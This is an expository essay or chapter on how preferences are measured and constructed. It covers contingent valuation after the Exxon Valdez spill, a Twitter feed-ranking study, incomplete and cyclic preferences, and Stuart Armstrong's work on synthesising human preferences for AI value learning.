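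Beshears and colleagues also suggest giving extra weight to the choices of experienced or well-informed people, and building statistical models that separate tastes from errors. These methods need assumptions that can't be inferred from choices alone. For example, a model can classify someone's impatience as an error only if it already includes a principle about how much her future should count. Beshears and colleagues think governments should give advice only where several methods agree, and should leave people free to ignore it.

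### Valuing a place that nobody visits

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Market prices give a fair idea of what fishing crews lost. Economists later used data on what visitors do and spend to estimate the lost recreation in Prince William Sound at about $4 million. But many Americans who would never visit the Sound also cared about it. A place's *passive use value* is what such people would give up to protect it.

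Someone who would pay $100 to keep the sound clean and someone who would pay nothing may buy the same things all their lives. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) say in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* that there are "neither obvious nor even subtle behavioral trails" from which to estimate the loss. Donations to conservation charities don't help much, because a person who values a place highly may still leave the giving to others.

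*Contingent valuation* is a survey method for filling this gap. Richard Carson, who led a study of the spill for the state of Alaska, describes and defends it in *Contingent Valuation: A Practical Alternative when Prices Aren't Available* (2012). The interviewer explains an environmental problem and a government plan to deal with it. She says that everyone will have to pay if the plan goes ahead, usually through a tax, then names a cost and asks whether the respondent would vote for the plan. The researchers randomly vary the cost between respondents, and ask afterwards whether they understood and believed the description. The Alaskan questionnaire ran to 39 pages, not counting maps and photographs.

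Yes-or-no votes can show the minimum average value people place on a plan without anyone having to name a value. Suppose 70 per cent of people vote yes at a cost of $10, 50 per cent at $30 and 20 per cent at $100. If they answer truthfully, 20 per cent value the plan at $100 or more, another 30 per cent at $30 or more, and another 20 per cent at $10 or more. The average value is then at least 0.2 × 100 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = $31.

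The Alaskan study estimated that Americans would pay roughly $30 per household to avoid a similar spill, or about $3 billion across the country's 100 million households. Exxon settled for about that amount, including some $2 billion it spent on response and restoration. The survey's estimate was more than 700 times the estimate for recreation, so it mattered a great deal whether people's answers reflected real preferences.

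### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Exxon had also hired economists to examine the method. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), by Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, describes a survey of 1,205 people in two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. The survey asked about covering waste-oil ponds in the southwestern United States, where ducks and other migratory waterfowl die when they land. One group read that the covers would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, another read 20,000 and a third read 200,000. The researchers asked each person the most they would pay, and the amounts did not rise with the number of birds.

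If people valued each additional bird saved, even if less than the one before, the third group should have offered more than the first. Daniel Kahneman had suggested earlier that respondents express a general wish to help the environment, and that the amount they offer has little to do with the particular good. A *scope test* checks whether stated value rises with the size of the good.

Carson objects that the questionnaire also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. Someone who cares whether the population survives could reasonably see little difference between these. When Michael Hanemann repeated the survey in a similar setting with 1 and 10 per cent of the population at risk, people offered substantially more to prevent the larger loss.

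This is a fair defence, but it relies on a guess about what respondents cared about. Someone who minds the suffering of each bird should pay more to save a hundred times as many. As with Erna and the last apple, we can make almost any answers look consistent if we can choose the concern afterwards. Hanemann's result helps because it comes from testing one of these concerns on new people.

The bird survey's design may also have made it harder to pass. Each respondent saw only one number, like the people who saw only one of Hsee's second-hand dictionaries. Few people know whether 20,000 dead birds is a lot. Respondents who saw all three versions would probably have offered more for 200,000, but we couldn't tell whether they had a value for birds or were just keeping their answers consistent, as the students who priced wine and keyboards did.

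In many later surveys, respondents did value goods of different sizes differently. Carson had found 30 such tests by 1997, each comparing separate groups, though a count of successes doesn't tell us how often surveys fail. In two large surveys, about pesticide deposits off Los Angeles and a conservation area in Australia, people said they would pay nearly twice as much for the larger good. This shows that respondents don't always ignore scope, but not that twice as much is the right amount.

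A stricter test requires values to add up. What people would pay for two lakes together should equal what they would pay for the first plus what they would pay for the second once they had bought the first. Peter Diamond and the economist Jerry Hausman (not the philosopher Daniel Hausman) reported in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?* (1994) that they knew of no survey that had passed such tests. Carson replies that the test requires people to imagine that they have already paid for the first good, which is difficult, and that students fail it even with coffee and pizza. The students' failure suggests that the problem is not unique to surveys, but it also makes it less likely that a consistent ordering guides what people buy in shops.

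### The NOAA panel's conditions

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules for assessing damage from oil spills, asked a panel of experts whether contingent valuation was reliable enough to use. The panel was chaired by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. One of the panel's concerns was that if a household would pay even $5 to prevent each of the many possible spills, leaks and losses of scenery, the total could exceed its income. Another was that respondents might also be paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause.

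The panel wanted surveys to ask people to vote on a plan with a stated cost, and to offer "no answer" alongside yes and no. It said interviewers should usually meet respondents face to face, describe the damage accurately, and remind them just before the vote of similar places that remain unharmed. They should also remind people that the money would come out of other spending, and ask afterwards why they voted as they did. When researchers had a choice of methods, the panel wanted them to use the one likely to give the lower value. It therefore recommended asking what people would pay to prevent a future spill, even though the correct measure of damage already done is the compensation they would accept for it.

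The panel would judge a survey "unreliable" if many people refused to answer, if the values didn't vary adequately with the size of the damage, or if respondents didn't understand the task or believe the description of how the area would recover. It would also do so if respondents couldn't explain their votes in terms of the plan's cost or value.

Arrow and colleagues argue that because nobody can check a passive use value against behaviour, stated values must at least be consistent before we trust that they correspond to something real. That seems right as a minimum, though consistent values can still be arbitrary, as in the anchoring experiments.

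The panel concluded that surveys meeting its conditions could be a "starting point" for a court deciding on damages. It expected hypothetical answers to be too high and knew of no mechanical way to correct them. It also proposed that the government value a few standard spills, so that later surveys could ask people whether they would pay more or less to prevent a new spill than a standard one. Market researchers had found surveys better at measuring how much people want one product relative to another than how much they want it in absolute terms, and the anchoring experiments suggest the same.

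### The size of hypothetical bias

*Hypothetical bias* is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the payment is real. Duffield and Patterson asked one group whether they would give money to keep water flowing in two Montana rivers, and asked another for actual donations. More people said they would give than gave. But among those who agreed, the hypothetical and real amounts didn't differ much, so most of the bias came from people who said they would give but wouldn't have paid anything.

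In 2005 James Murphy and colleagues combined experiments of this kind. Carson reports that they found a median ratio of 1.35, so in a typical experiment people who answered hypothetically said they would pay $135 for every $100 that others actually paid. A few experiments had far larger ratios, which raised the mean.

A 1996 meta-analysis by Carson and three co-authors seems to show the opposite. It covered 83 studies of goods whose value can be estimated from behaviour as well as from surveys. For instance, economists can estimate the value of a fishing lake from how far people travel to it, or the value of clean air from house prices. Across 616 comparisons, the survey value was on average 0.89 times the behavioural one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.81 to 0.96, and the correlation between the two was 0.78.

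These results can both be right because they concern different comparisons. Murphy's experiments compare hypothetical answers with actual payments for the same thing. In Carson's meta-analysis, the behavioural values are themselves estimates, which depend on assumptions such as the cost of an hour's driving. Large errors in both directions can also average out to a ratio near 1. Carson notes that journals mostly published comparisons with ratios either close to 1 or very large, so people on either side can pick results that suit them. Every good in the 1996 comparison was one that people visit, buy or live near. To apply the result to a wilderness that nobody visits, we have to assume that people answer equally well about things they have no experience of, when no one can check their answers.

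### Why consequences change the answer

A procedure is *incentive compatible* if telling the truth is in the respondent's interest. In 2007, Carson and Theodore Groves worked out when a survey question meets this condition. Their main requirement is that the question be *consequential*, meaning that the respondent cares about the outcome and believes her answer may affect it.

Suppose that a plan is worth v dollars to a woman and would cost her c in tax. She thinks there is a probability p that her answer will decide whether the government goes ahead. Voting yes instead of no then gains her, on average,

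p(v − c).

If p is above zero, this is positive when the plan is worth more than it costs and negative when it is worth less, so she should vote truthfully however small p is. If p is zero, no answer serves her better than any other, and economic theory doesn't predict which she will give. Carson therefore thinks that experiments in which researchers repeatedly tell people their answers are "purely hypothetical" reveal little about a good survey.

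The argument has two further conditions. The government must be able to make her pay if the plan goes ahead, and her answer must not influence later offers. If she expects the government to come back with a cheaper plan, she may vote against one that costs $50 although it is worth $60 to her. With other kinds of questions, the same self-interest leads to false answers:

| Question | Best answer for someone who wants the good | Likely error |
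|---|---|---|
| Would you vote for this plan at a fixed tax of $30? | Yes, if it is worth more than $30 to her | None |
| Would you donate if we launched an appeal? | Yes, then let others give | Too high |
| Would you buy this new product if we made it? | Yes, then decide once it is on sale | Too high |
| Would you buy this existing product at its current price? | No, to encourage a price cut | Too low |
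| What is the most you would pay, if we will charge you that amount? | A low figure | Too low |

In 1954, Paul Samuelson predicted that people would understate their interest in public goods. Most critics of contingent valuation worry about overstatement instead. Carson argues that both happen, depending on what effect respondents expect their answers to have.

Incentives also complicate the test of procedure invariance. In a second survey for Exxon, about oil spills, Desvousges and colleagues found that 34 per cent of people agreed to pay $1,000 when asked for that amount, while only 3 per cent named $1,000 or more when asked for their maximum. This gap doesn't prove that people had two orderings, because a person with one fixed value might answer the two questions differently if the incentives differ. I doubt that incentives explain the whole gap, because 34 per cent is implausibly high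 for truthful votes. It seems more likely that the suggested figure influenced people, as the digits of a social security number did. The 34 per cent figure alone would imply an average value of at least $340 per household.

The best evidence that consequential questions work comes from comparing surveys with referendums. In a few American cases, researchers have asked people about a proposal in nearly the same words as an actual referendum. Carson reports that support in the surveys is close to support in the votes, and somewhat below it if "don't know" answers are counted as no.

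However, incentive compatibility only gives people a reason to answer honestly. The calculation above assumes that the woman already has a value v. If she doesn't, the chance to influence a policy gives her a reason to form one, but when p is tiny, she has hardly any reason to form it carefully. Lichtenstein and Slovic's roulette experiment rewarded honest prices, but most of the men in it still reversed their preferences. So making an answer consequential can remove lies and idle answers without showing that the preference existed before the question.

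### Hausman's objection and Carson's reply

In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012), Jerry Hausman concludes that twenty years of research have failed to solve the method's problems. He writes that respondents often have no stable preferences and are "inventing their answers on the fly". He thinks contingent valuation studies should have "zero weight in public decision-making" until their defenders solve these problems, and he would leave the decisions to habitat restoration experts and the political process.

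Carson replies that leaving passive-use value out of a cost-benefit analysis in effect sets it at zero, which is almost certainly wrong when the public cares about the good being valued. He grants that many surveys are poor, but he thinks that careful ones predict votes and that their remaining faults also appear in markets.

Carson and Hausman had both worked on the spill. Carson discloses that he was principal investigator for the economic part of the government's damage assessment. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* records that Hausman edited a collection of research sponsored by Exxon and that several critics testified on behalf of oil and chemical companies. These ties are a reason to prefer tests that others have repeated to either side's summary of the literature. The disagreement continued after the case ended. In *From Hopeless to Curious?*, Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) answered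 Hausman without claiming that the matter was settled. One of them, John Whitehead, was still exchanging papers with critics in 2024, as he recounts in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*.

People may well invent their answers, as Hausman argues, and the answers can still be useful. Voters also form opinions about unfamiliar proposals during a campaign, and we count their votes. A constructed answer can predict another answer that people construct in the same way, which is probably why surveys forecast referendums. For the same reason, Carson's evidence from ballots can't show that respondents had a value for the wilderness before the interviewer arrived. The main difficulty for a court is that it wants a sum of money, and money values seem to be the easiest part of a preference to shift.

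### Choosing treatments that don't exist yet

Health researchers often use a related method, the *discrete choice experiment*. Patients choose repeatedly between imaginary treatments that differ in features such as cost, waiting time and side effects, and researchers use a statistical model to estimate how much weight patients give each feature. Researchers use this method partly because insurance rules and drug approvals limit what patients can choose in practice. *Stated patient preferences for overnight at-home diagnostic assessment of sleep disorders* points out that researchers can't learn from actual choices how patients value treatments that aren't available yet. It also cites research suggesting that good choice experiments "can predict choice behavior well".

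Correctly predicting choices from stated preferences is less impressive when most people make the same choice. If 90 of 100 patients accept a screening test, a forecast that everybody will accept is right for 90 of them, though it contains no information about their preferences and is wrong about everyone who refuses. Hypothetical bias would produce such a forecast, because people find it easy to say yes to a test they don't have to attend. To make a convincing case, researchers should therefore report the model's accuracy separately for patients who accepted and patients who refused. They should also ask the questions well before the real choice, since patients who have just answered a questionnaire may act to match their answers.

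*Preferences as fairness judgments* doubts that these experiments measure stable rankings at all, partly because ranking so many alternatives completely and consistently would be an enormous mental burden. A model could still predict people's choices well even if they had no such ranking. For example, if patients mostly care about avoiding pain, that partial preference may determine nearly every choice a hospital offers them.

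### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies observe far more behaviour than economists do. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting whether a user would respond to them in any of ten ways, such as replying, retweeting or lingering for two minutes. This kind of ranking treats engagement as a revealed preference. In internal experiments, users had spent more time on Twitter with the ranked feed than with one that showed the newest posts first.

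In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter users wanted the tweets that the ranking gave them. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, mixed the two sets together, and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

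Tweets in the ranked feed scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on anger than those in the chronological feed, and its political tweets scored 0.75 higher. They also left people feeling worse about their political opponents. Yet users rated the ranked tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, though they rated the political ones 0.18 worse. The conflict between engagement and stated preferences was therefore modest and mostly about politics.

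For political tweets, behaviour does look like the worse guide. An angry reply counts as engagement, even if the person who writes it wishes she had never seen the tweet. She was also reacting to a tweet the algorithm put in front of her rather than choosing one from a menu. Twitter did let users switch to the chronological feed, but staying with the ranked one was a passive choice, which is the first of the conditions under which Beshears and colleagues distrust behaviour. This weakens any defence of revealed preference that treats those who stayed as having chosen the ranking.

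*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reuses these data to study which accounts the ranking makes visible. It mentions a common criticism of research on feeds, that algorithms may simply reflect preferences they have learned from users. Asking the same users about the tweets partly answers this criticism, but their answers have weaknesses too. People may have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy political fights, or may have tired of judging some twenty tweets in a row. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

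Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on people's stated preferences by picking the ten tweets each person had rated best. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. There may have been few civil tweets from opponents to include, since the pool held only about twenty tweets, half of them selected for engagement. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without partisan hostility, the feed became much less hostile and no longer showed people more of their own side.

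## Building an ordering from partial and conflicting judgements

When Milli and colleagues built a feed from people's ratings, they had to break ties with a rule their users hadn't supplied. Ana would have a similar problem if she tried to rank everything the canteen serves. She has never compared some of the dishes, and her reasons for liking others conflict. A ranking that she or someone else assembles from such judgements is a synthesised ordering. What we can learn about her from it depends on how its maker filled the gaps and settled the conflicts.

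### Gaps in a ranking

Suppose Ana prefers curry to salad but hasn't compared soup with either. Three strict orderings fit this judgement, with soup first, second or last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies incomplete preferences by whether there is exactly one way to complete them, several ways, or none.

Perhaps Ana had the soup last winter and hated it, and would remember this if she thought for a moment. Then only the ordering with soup last is right, and she would discover it by reflecting. Or she might put soup first if she thought about the cold weather, and last if she thought about how hungry she would be by four o'clock. Neither thought is a mistake, so nothing determines in advance which ordering she will reach. She may also be unable to weigh the two options against each other. In the encyclopedia's examples, someone may be unable to say whether she would rather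 two particular acquaintances died or one particular friend, or whether it would be worse to lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda.

These possibilities correspond to positions in the debate about preference reversals. Under Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, each gap has one solution, which people find with practice. Slovic's account of construction implies that many gaps have several solutions. As with the bets, we can tell the two possibilities apart by leading Ana to the comparison from different starting points, such as the weather on one day and her appetite on another.

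### Sorbet, pie and whipped cream

It is less obvious that a gap can survive when someone knows everything relevant and has thought about it. The best-known argument that it can is the *small-improvement argument*. The philosopher Ruth Chang sets it out in *Hard Choices*, where a diner tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and considers only which tastes better to her at that moment:

1. Neither the sorbet nor the pie tastes better to her.
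2. The pie with whipped cream tastes better to her than the plain pie.
3. The pie with cream doesn't taste better to her than the sorbet.
4. If the sorbet and the plain pie were equally good, anything better than the pie would also be better than the sorbet.
5. So the sorbet and the plain pie aren't equally good, and neither is better than the other.

Leonard Savage used related premises in 1954 to distinguish preference from indifference. In 1974, Ronald de Sousa gave what Chang believes is the first version of the full argument.

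The argument resembles the case of the thousand cups of coffee, where the problem arises because nobody can taste a single grain of sugar. Chang avoids this problem by making the improvement large enough to taste. For example, if the diner can't taste one dollop of cream, Chang can add a second dollop and some cinnamon.

A critic could say that one dessert really is better and the diner just can't tell which. Chang answers that the diner is the authority on how things taste to her now, apart from a small margin of error. This is a good answer for desserts, but it is harder to apply to a choice between philosophy and law, since nobody can sample both careers in full. Chang thinks we can still be "practically certain" that neither career is better and that they aren't equally good, as someone on her way to work can be sure enough that she turned off the kitchen lights. But much of what makes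 one career better than another lies years ahead, so a person choosing between them should rarely be that sure.

Others, including John Broome, think it may be *indeterminate* which option is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. Chang rejects this because it would make it rational to settle the matter arbitrarily, which she thinks misses what is hard about such choices. She thinks the options are comparable but *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. This dispute matters more for what a rational person should do next than for whether she has an ordering, because on Chang's account neither dessert is at least as good as the other, so completeness fails.

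A gap of this kind requires more than the lack of a common unit. No unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement plainly contributes more to a person's life.

### Picking, and keeping what one has

The diner will probably still eat one of the desserts. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser's *Picking and Choosing* (1977) reserves the word *choosing* for decisions based on reasons. Someone who is strictly indifferent between the options *picks*, as a shopper picks one of several identical soup cans.

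A shopper who likes saving money will take whichever can is a penny cheaper, so a tiny improvement is enough for her to choose a can rather than pick one arbitrarily. Adding cream to the pie doesn't settle the diner's choice in this way. The diner may pick a dessert as arbitrarily as the shopper picks a can, but she isn't indifferent between the desserts.

This difference can leave Ana worse off. Suppose she has the pie with cream. She swaps it for the sorbet, since neither is better, and then swaps the sorbet for the plain pie for the same reason. She now has a dessert she likes less than the one she started with. Swapping identical cans can't make her worse off in this way.

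Mandler's introduction to his book *Economics without Preferences* recommends an obvious protection, which is to keep what one has unless something better comes along. Michael Mandler is an economist who argues that people can rationally lack preferences between some options. If Ana follows his rule, her decisions look like this:

| She has | She is offered | What she does | Preference her choice seems to reveal |
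|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pie | Sorbet | Keeps the pie | Plain pie over sorbet |
| Sorbet | Pie with cream | Keeps the sorbet | Sorbet over pie with cream |
| Plain pie | Pie with cream | Swaps | Pie with cream over plain pie |

Her apparent preferences form a cycle, but nobody can use her as a money pump, because she refuses every swap except the one that gives her a dessert she likes better.

Mandler's explanation in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005) depends on separating two things that economists call preference. Ana's *psychological* preferences are her judgements about which dessert is better, and they are incomplete. Her *revealed* preferences are whatever her choices show, and an experimenter can make them complete by insisting that she choose from every pair. This completeness is trivial, because any answer to a forced question supplies it. Mandler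 calls behaviour like Ana's "rational intransitivity of choice".

The same reasoning could explain why people often ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. Suppose Ana would certainly sell her mug for £8 and would certainly buy one like it for £3, but has no judgement about any price in between. If she keeps what she has when in doubt, she will ask £8 as a seller and offer £3 as a buyer. The more usual explanation is that owning the mug changes her preferences. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this in effect treats Ana with a mug and Ana without one as different people, so we can't say whether a trade makes her better off.

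In psychology, *Choices without preferences* (2025) develops a similar theory. It divides a decision into evaluation, in which a person works out what she prefers, and implementation, in which she decides what to do with preferences that may be incomplete. On this account, sellers ask high prices because they are cautious in implementation, not because they weigh losses more heavily than gains in evaluation. The theory also covers the arbitrary but orderly prices that Ariely and colleagues found, because someone with a range of acceptable prices can settle on one figure and stay consistent with it. Such behaviour is reasonable if preferences are incomplete, but to establish that incompleteness causes it, one would have to show that people lack a judgement within the range. A first test would be to ask Ana to choose between £5 and a mug when she owns neither, since her answer should be easy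 to sway if she has no view.

### Committing to an option

Keeping the status quo doesn't help someone who has just finished university and must do something next. She can still be stuck between two careers after she has done all the calculations. Ullmann-Margalit (2007), in *Difficult Choices*, argues that rational choice theory has no room for choices that are difficult in principle. In that theory, the aim is to maximise some value, so the only difficulty is in the calculation.

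Chang thinks she can then create a reason by committing herself. *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will* (2013) gives the example of Harry, who is $50 short of the price of a Broadway show. You don't have a reason to pay for every stranger who wants to see a show, but you may have one if Harry is your child or your lover. Chang argues that, in love, a commitment can itself be the source of such reasons. Such a commitment differs from a promise, which gives you a reason only because there is already a general reason to keep promises.

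Chang (2009), in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, applies the idea to careers. Some people have most reason to work on Wall Street, others to teach or scuba dive. She doubts that passive facts about their psychology and surroundings fully explain these differences. In her view, people partly create them by an act of will.

If Chang is right, a graduate who commits to teaching rather than law can correctly rank teaching first, even though neither ranking was correct before she committed. A coin toss could also have led her to teach, but it wouldn't have given her a new reason to keep teaching if a law firm later offered her a job.

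This may make reasons too easy to create, since it seems a person could gain a reason to count blades of grass just by committing to it. Chang limits the will's role to cases where other reasons don't settle the choice, as with the graduate. Another worry is that more ordinary facts might explain her reasons to stay without Chang's theory. After a year, she will know her pupils and have skills she would lose by leaving, and these are reasons on anybody's view. The theory is needed only for the first morning, when nothing has changed except her commitment. It is hard to think of a test that would then separate a new reason from mere determination, but on either view her ranking began with the decision.

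### Cutting a cycle

Sometimes a person has too many judgements rather than too few. Suppose Ana wants to rank three films, X, Y and Z, by their story, acting and photography:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | X | Y | Z |
| Acting | Y | Z | X |
| Photography | Z | X | Y |

If she compares two films at a time and prefers the one that wins on more criteria, she will prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two criteria to one. She is in the same position as Guala's car buyer and hiring committee. Voting theorists call the committee's version Condorcet's paradox. In *Conflict and Social Agency*, Levi (1982) traces comparisons between one mind and a group back to Plato's *Republic*.

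To get an ordering, Ana has to give up at least one of the three preferences. Giving up a different one produces a different ordering:

| Preference she gives up | Resulting ordering | Criterion that gives the same ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Z over X | X, Y, Z | Story |
| X over Y | Y, Z, X | Acting |
| Y over Z | Z, X, Y | Photography |

Each solution keeps two of her preferences and drops one, so counting how many each keeps won't help her choose. Scoring the films doesn't help either if she treats the criteria equally. With 2 points for best, 1 for middle and 0 for worst on each criterion, every film gets 3 points.

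Unequal weights settle the ranking. If the story has a weight of 0.4 and the other criteria 0.3 each, X scores 1.1, Y 1.0 and Z 0.9. But if Ana moves the extra tenth from the story to the acting, Y scores 1.1, Z 1.0 and X 0.9, so a small change sends X from first place to last. If she has always cared slightly more about stories, the cycle came only from counting the criteria equally and her ranking has one right solution, but it has several if the weights shift with her mood.

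Even with cyclic preferences, Ana can rule some options out. Suppose the cinema also offers a scratched print of X. Ana prefers the good print, but the scratched one compares with Y and Z just as the good one does. In *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, Thoma (2024) discusses a rule from the theory of tournaments that excludes an option A if the agent prefers some option B to A and to everything she prefers A to. The rule excludes the scratched print because the good print meets this condition. It permits X, Y and Z, so Ana can choose a film for tonight sensibly without having an ordering. If she applies the rule to a whole series of trades, it also stops her from being used as a money pump, because keeping her original stamp and all her money excludes ending up with the same stamp and 30 cents less.

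### Ten Star Wars films

Stuart Armstrong, who studies how an AI system could learn what people want, used this process to rank ten Star Wars films in *Preference synthesis illustrated* (2020). He published the ranking as an example of how a person builds one. He put *The Empire Strikes Back* first, followed by *Return of the Jedi*, *The Last Jedi* and *Rogue One*. *A New Hope* and *The Rise of Skywalker* tied for fifth, followed by *The Force Awakens*, *Revenge of the Sith*, *Attack of the Clones* and, a long way behind, *The Phantom Menace*.

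Armstrong says this order "didn't exist in my head" until he made it. He was clear from the start that *Empire* was very good, that *The Phantom Menace* was terrible, and how *A New Hope* compared with *The Force Awakens*, which he considers essentially the same film. Placing *Empire* first, *The Phantom Menace* last and *A New Hope* above *The Force Awakens*, with no other judgements, would have left 20,160 of the 3,628,800 possible strict orderings.

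He narrowed these down by comparing films on whichever criteria came to mind. *Rogue One* could have gone in many places: lower if he emphasised emotional arcs, higher if he emphasised an exciting story or the cost of war. He then tried to make the ordering transitive by removing circles. Where he had placed two films relative to all the others and still couldn't compare them, he used an equals sign or "at least as good as".

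Armstrong thinks he would have ranked the films substantially differently at another time or in another mood. This is plausible, but he made only one ranking, and he made it to illustrate a theory that implies such rankings vary. He could test this better by ranking the films again a year later without looking at the old list.

His earlier judgements still limited the ranking, though they didn't determine it. He had hoped to put *Revenge of the Sith* higher, because he thought it a decent film and wanted the ranking to show this. But it lost every comparison with the films outside its trilogy, so he left it near the bottom.

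Armstrong also asked whether *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences, had guided him. He suggested three: he wanted to avoid circular preferences, he favoured criteria he could defend, and he wanted *Revenge of the Sith* to do well. He admitted that the last looked more like an ordinary preference. In the comments, Gordon Worley doubted that people have meta-preferences that behave systematically. He thinks preferences exist only at the moment of decision, and that we can observe little more than statistical regularities in them. When Armstrong asked how he would classify "I want to be a more generous person", Worley called it a regularity over regularities.

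Worley's description omits that such a wish can lead someone to constrain his later choices. A man who wants to be more generous may set up a monthly donation so that he gives even when he feels less generous. But the doubt is serious for anyone who hopes to settle conflicts by appealing to meta-preferences. If on Monday Ana wants a consistent ranking of films, and on Tuesday she would rather follow her mood, her meta-preferences are no steadier than the preferences they are supposed to organise.

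### From partial preferences to a utility function

Armstrong's film ranking was an informal trial of a method he had proposed for AI systems. The method starts with partial preferences, such as "I wish I were rich", which he locates in people's mental models of the world. Each preference is weighted by how strongly the person holds it.

Most people aren't thinking about most of their preferences at any given moment, so the system has to ask about them. Because a question can create the preference it is meant to reveal, Armstrong limits the system to *one-step hypotheticals*, brief descriptions of imaginary situations that bring out a reaction without leading the person through a long argument.

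One of Armstrong's examples concerns the fire at Notre-Dame. Ten firefighters could go in to save a famous relic, but there is a 10 per cent chance that all of them would die. Someone who answers that no object is worth a human life has expressed a single partial preference. Armstrong's own answer considered the relic's history, the feelings of believers, the risks firefighters accept and the expected number of deaths. He regards that answer as a collection of partial preferences connected by reasoning, and would want the system to separate them.

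The system then groups similar partial preferences, extends each to situations the person hasn't considered, puts them on a common scale and adds them up according to their weights, which meta-preferences can raise or lower. The result is a utility function, a form Armstrong chooses mainly because he expects it to be more stable than the preferences it came from. He says the system constructs this function rather than discovering it.

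The ordering depends heavily on how the method fills gaps in the person's judgements. An early version, which Armstrong has since replaced, spaced each chain of situations the person had ranked evenly around zero, so three situations would get utilities of −2, 0 and 2. Suppose someone prefers more company when everyone has enough to eat, and prefers a good welfare system when she is living in extreme poverty. These preferences form separate chains, each centred on zero, so the formula gives living in poverty the same average utility as living in plenty. A reader pointed out this problem. The person would surely reject the result, but neither of her two judgements rules it out, so she would have to supply a third that does.

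*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* suggests that most of the difficulty is probably hidden in the first step, extracting partial preferences, because the system must already understand the model of the world the person is using. It also warns that people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine followed them.

Armstrong expects that an AI system could improve on what he did with the films and produce a less variable picture of his preferences. A less variable picture isn't always more accurate, though. A program that always discards the preference for Z over X will rank Ana's three films the same way every time, but that consistency comes from the program's rule rather than from Ana's preferences.

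### Three accounts of the same lunches

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a person's preferences cannot be inferred from her behaviour alone, however much of it is observed. They imagine an observer who knows her *policy*, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. The observer wants to split this policy into a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns rewards into actions and includes all her biases.

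Suppose Ana's policy is to take curry if there is any, otherwise soup, and otherwise salad. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three ways to split any policy, which give the following accounts of Ana:

| Account | Reward for the dish she takes | Reward for any other dish | How she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| She maximises R | 1 | 0 | Takes the dish with the highest reward |
| She minimises −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the dish with the lowest reward |
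| She has no goal | 0 | 0 | Follows the rule "curry, then soup, then salad" |

On the second account, Ana always chooses the available lunch she likes least. All three accounts predict the same lunches, so watching her for longer can't show which is correct. Any reward function fits her policy if we combine it with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that policy.

When several theories fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Given any account of Ana, a short piece of code can compute her policy, and a little more can turn that policy into any of the three accounts above, so none of the three can be much longer than the shortest possible account. Reversing the sign of both the rewards and the planner also takes very little code, so we can't use simplicity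 to determine whether she loves curry or hates it.

The account most of us would believe is probably longer. It might describe Ana as liking curry best but being swayed by a card on the counter, and it would have to specify how much the card sways her. Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal arguments that this account is longer, and they label the claim a conjecture. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, so their result assumes a language in which these basic operations are short.

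They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People constantly judge one another's preferences and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Armstrong's decision to look for preferences in mental models is also a normative assumption.

The result covers only evidence from behaviour. Looking inside Ana's head might help us test the account with no goal. Finding that nothing there represents the value of a dish would support it, while finding that changing such a representation changes her choices would count against it. The account on which she minimises is harder to rule out, because a brain signal that rises when she sees curry could represent how good it is or how bad it is. We would say it represents how good curry is, because she smiles and says she likes it.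 That is surely right, but it assumes that people smile at what they like.

### What the finished ranking is for

A commenter called Pattern asked Armstrong whether his synthesised ranking related to decisions or only gave him a consistent set of ratings. Armstrong had said that one of the features he considered was how much he wanted to watch each film, so several answers are possible.

Armstrong's ranking could report what he cares about, even though he says he had no ordering before he made it. Thoma argues that people begin deliberating with attitudes to particular features of their options and reach an overall preference only near the end. She treats that preference as a fallible summary of what they care about, and in this sense Armstrong's list could be wrong. If he had put *The Phantom Menace* above *Empire*, he would have misrepresented himself. It would also be a mistake to rank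 one film below another that is worse in some respect and better in none. In the middle of the list, where his judgements conflicted, there may have been no correct order.

Armstrong also knew that other people would read his list, which led him to use arguments he could defend. He really liked *The Rise of Skywalker* but felt he couldn't justify placing it above *A New Hope*. Readers can fairly judge a public list by the reasons given for it, but a list based on defensible reasons may be a poor guide to what he would watch alone.

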